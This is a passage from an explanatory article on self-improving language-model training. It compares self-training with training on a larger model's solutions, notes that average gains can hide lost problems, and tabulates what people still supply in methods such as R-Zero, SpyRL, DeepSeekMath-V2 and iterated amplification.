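The untrained model had solved each of the 22 problems at most five times. Training on the larger model's solutions clearly helped with these problems, so the test could detect such gains. Training on the model's own solutions helped little, even when they were selected with an answer key. A perfect judge wouldn't have fixed this, because a judge can only choose from what the model writes. For the ten problems the untrained model had never solved, the difference between training on the larger model's solutions and self-training was too small to be conclusive.

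Training also made the model worse at some problems it could already solve. On a separate set of 1,163 problems near the limit of the model's ability, 88 went from usually solved to usually failed after majority-vote training, and 106 did after training with the answer key. Retesting an unchanged model typically produced about eight such changes. Average accuracy still rose by 5.6 points in the answer-key run, similar to the example where a rising average concealed lost questions.

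These results fit the sharpening account, but the training lasted only three rounds and adjusted only a small set of added parameters in one model. The much longer ProRL run suggests that some gains take more training to appear. Audits like this also need correct answers to check against, so nobody can yet apply them directly to poems or advice. The human preferences for SpyRL's stories are evidence of better writing, but they can't show whether the model learned something new or only used its existing skill more consistently.

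### What people still decide

Yang and colleagues picture a future in which people only start the loop and the model then improves without them. In iterated amplification, a person's decisions continue to define the task. The methods differ in how much they leave for people to supply:

| Method | What people supply |
|---|---|
| Self-rewarding models | Instructions for grading |
| R-Zero | Instructions for inventing problems, and the voting rule |
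| G-Zero | Instructions for questions and hints, and rules for filtering the results |
| SpyRL | Source documents and the rules of the game |
| Self-trained verification | Problems with correct solutions |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Judgements about the verifier's criticisms |
| Iterated amplification | Decisions about how to divide tasks and combine answers |

G-Zero and self-trained verification resemble iterated amplification in structure. In each, a model does better with help, and training teaches it to do as well without it. But no person decides what counts as useful help or how to use it. DeepSeekMath-V2 is closer to the reward-based version of amplification, because human judgement shapes the system that evaluates the work.

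Iterated amplification needs a person working with copies of the model to give better answers than the model gives alone, and this advantage can disappear when the copies share a misconception. The person matters most when a question depends on values, as in the 2018 paper's example of choosing between two public transport designs. If the choice were made by majority vote among the model's own answers, and 60 per cent of them favoured the cheaper design, training would make the model favour it more often, regardless of what passengers wanted.
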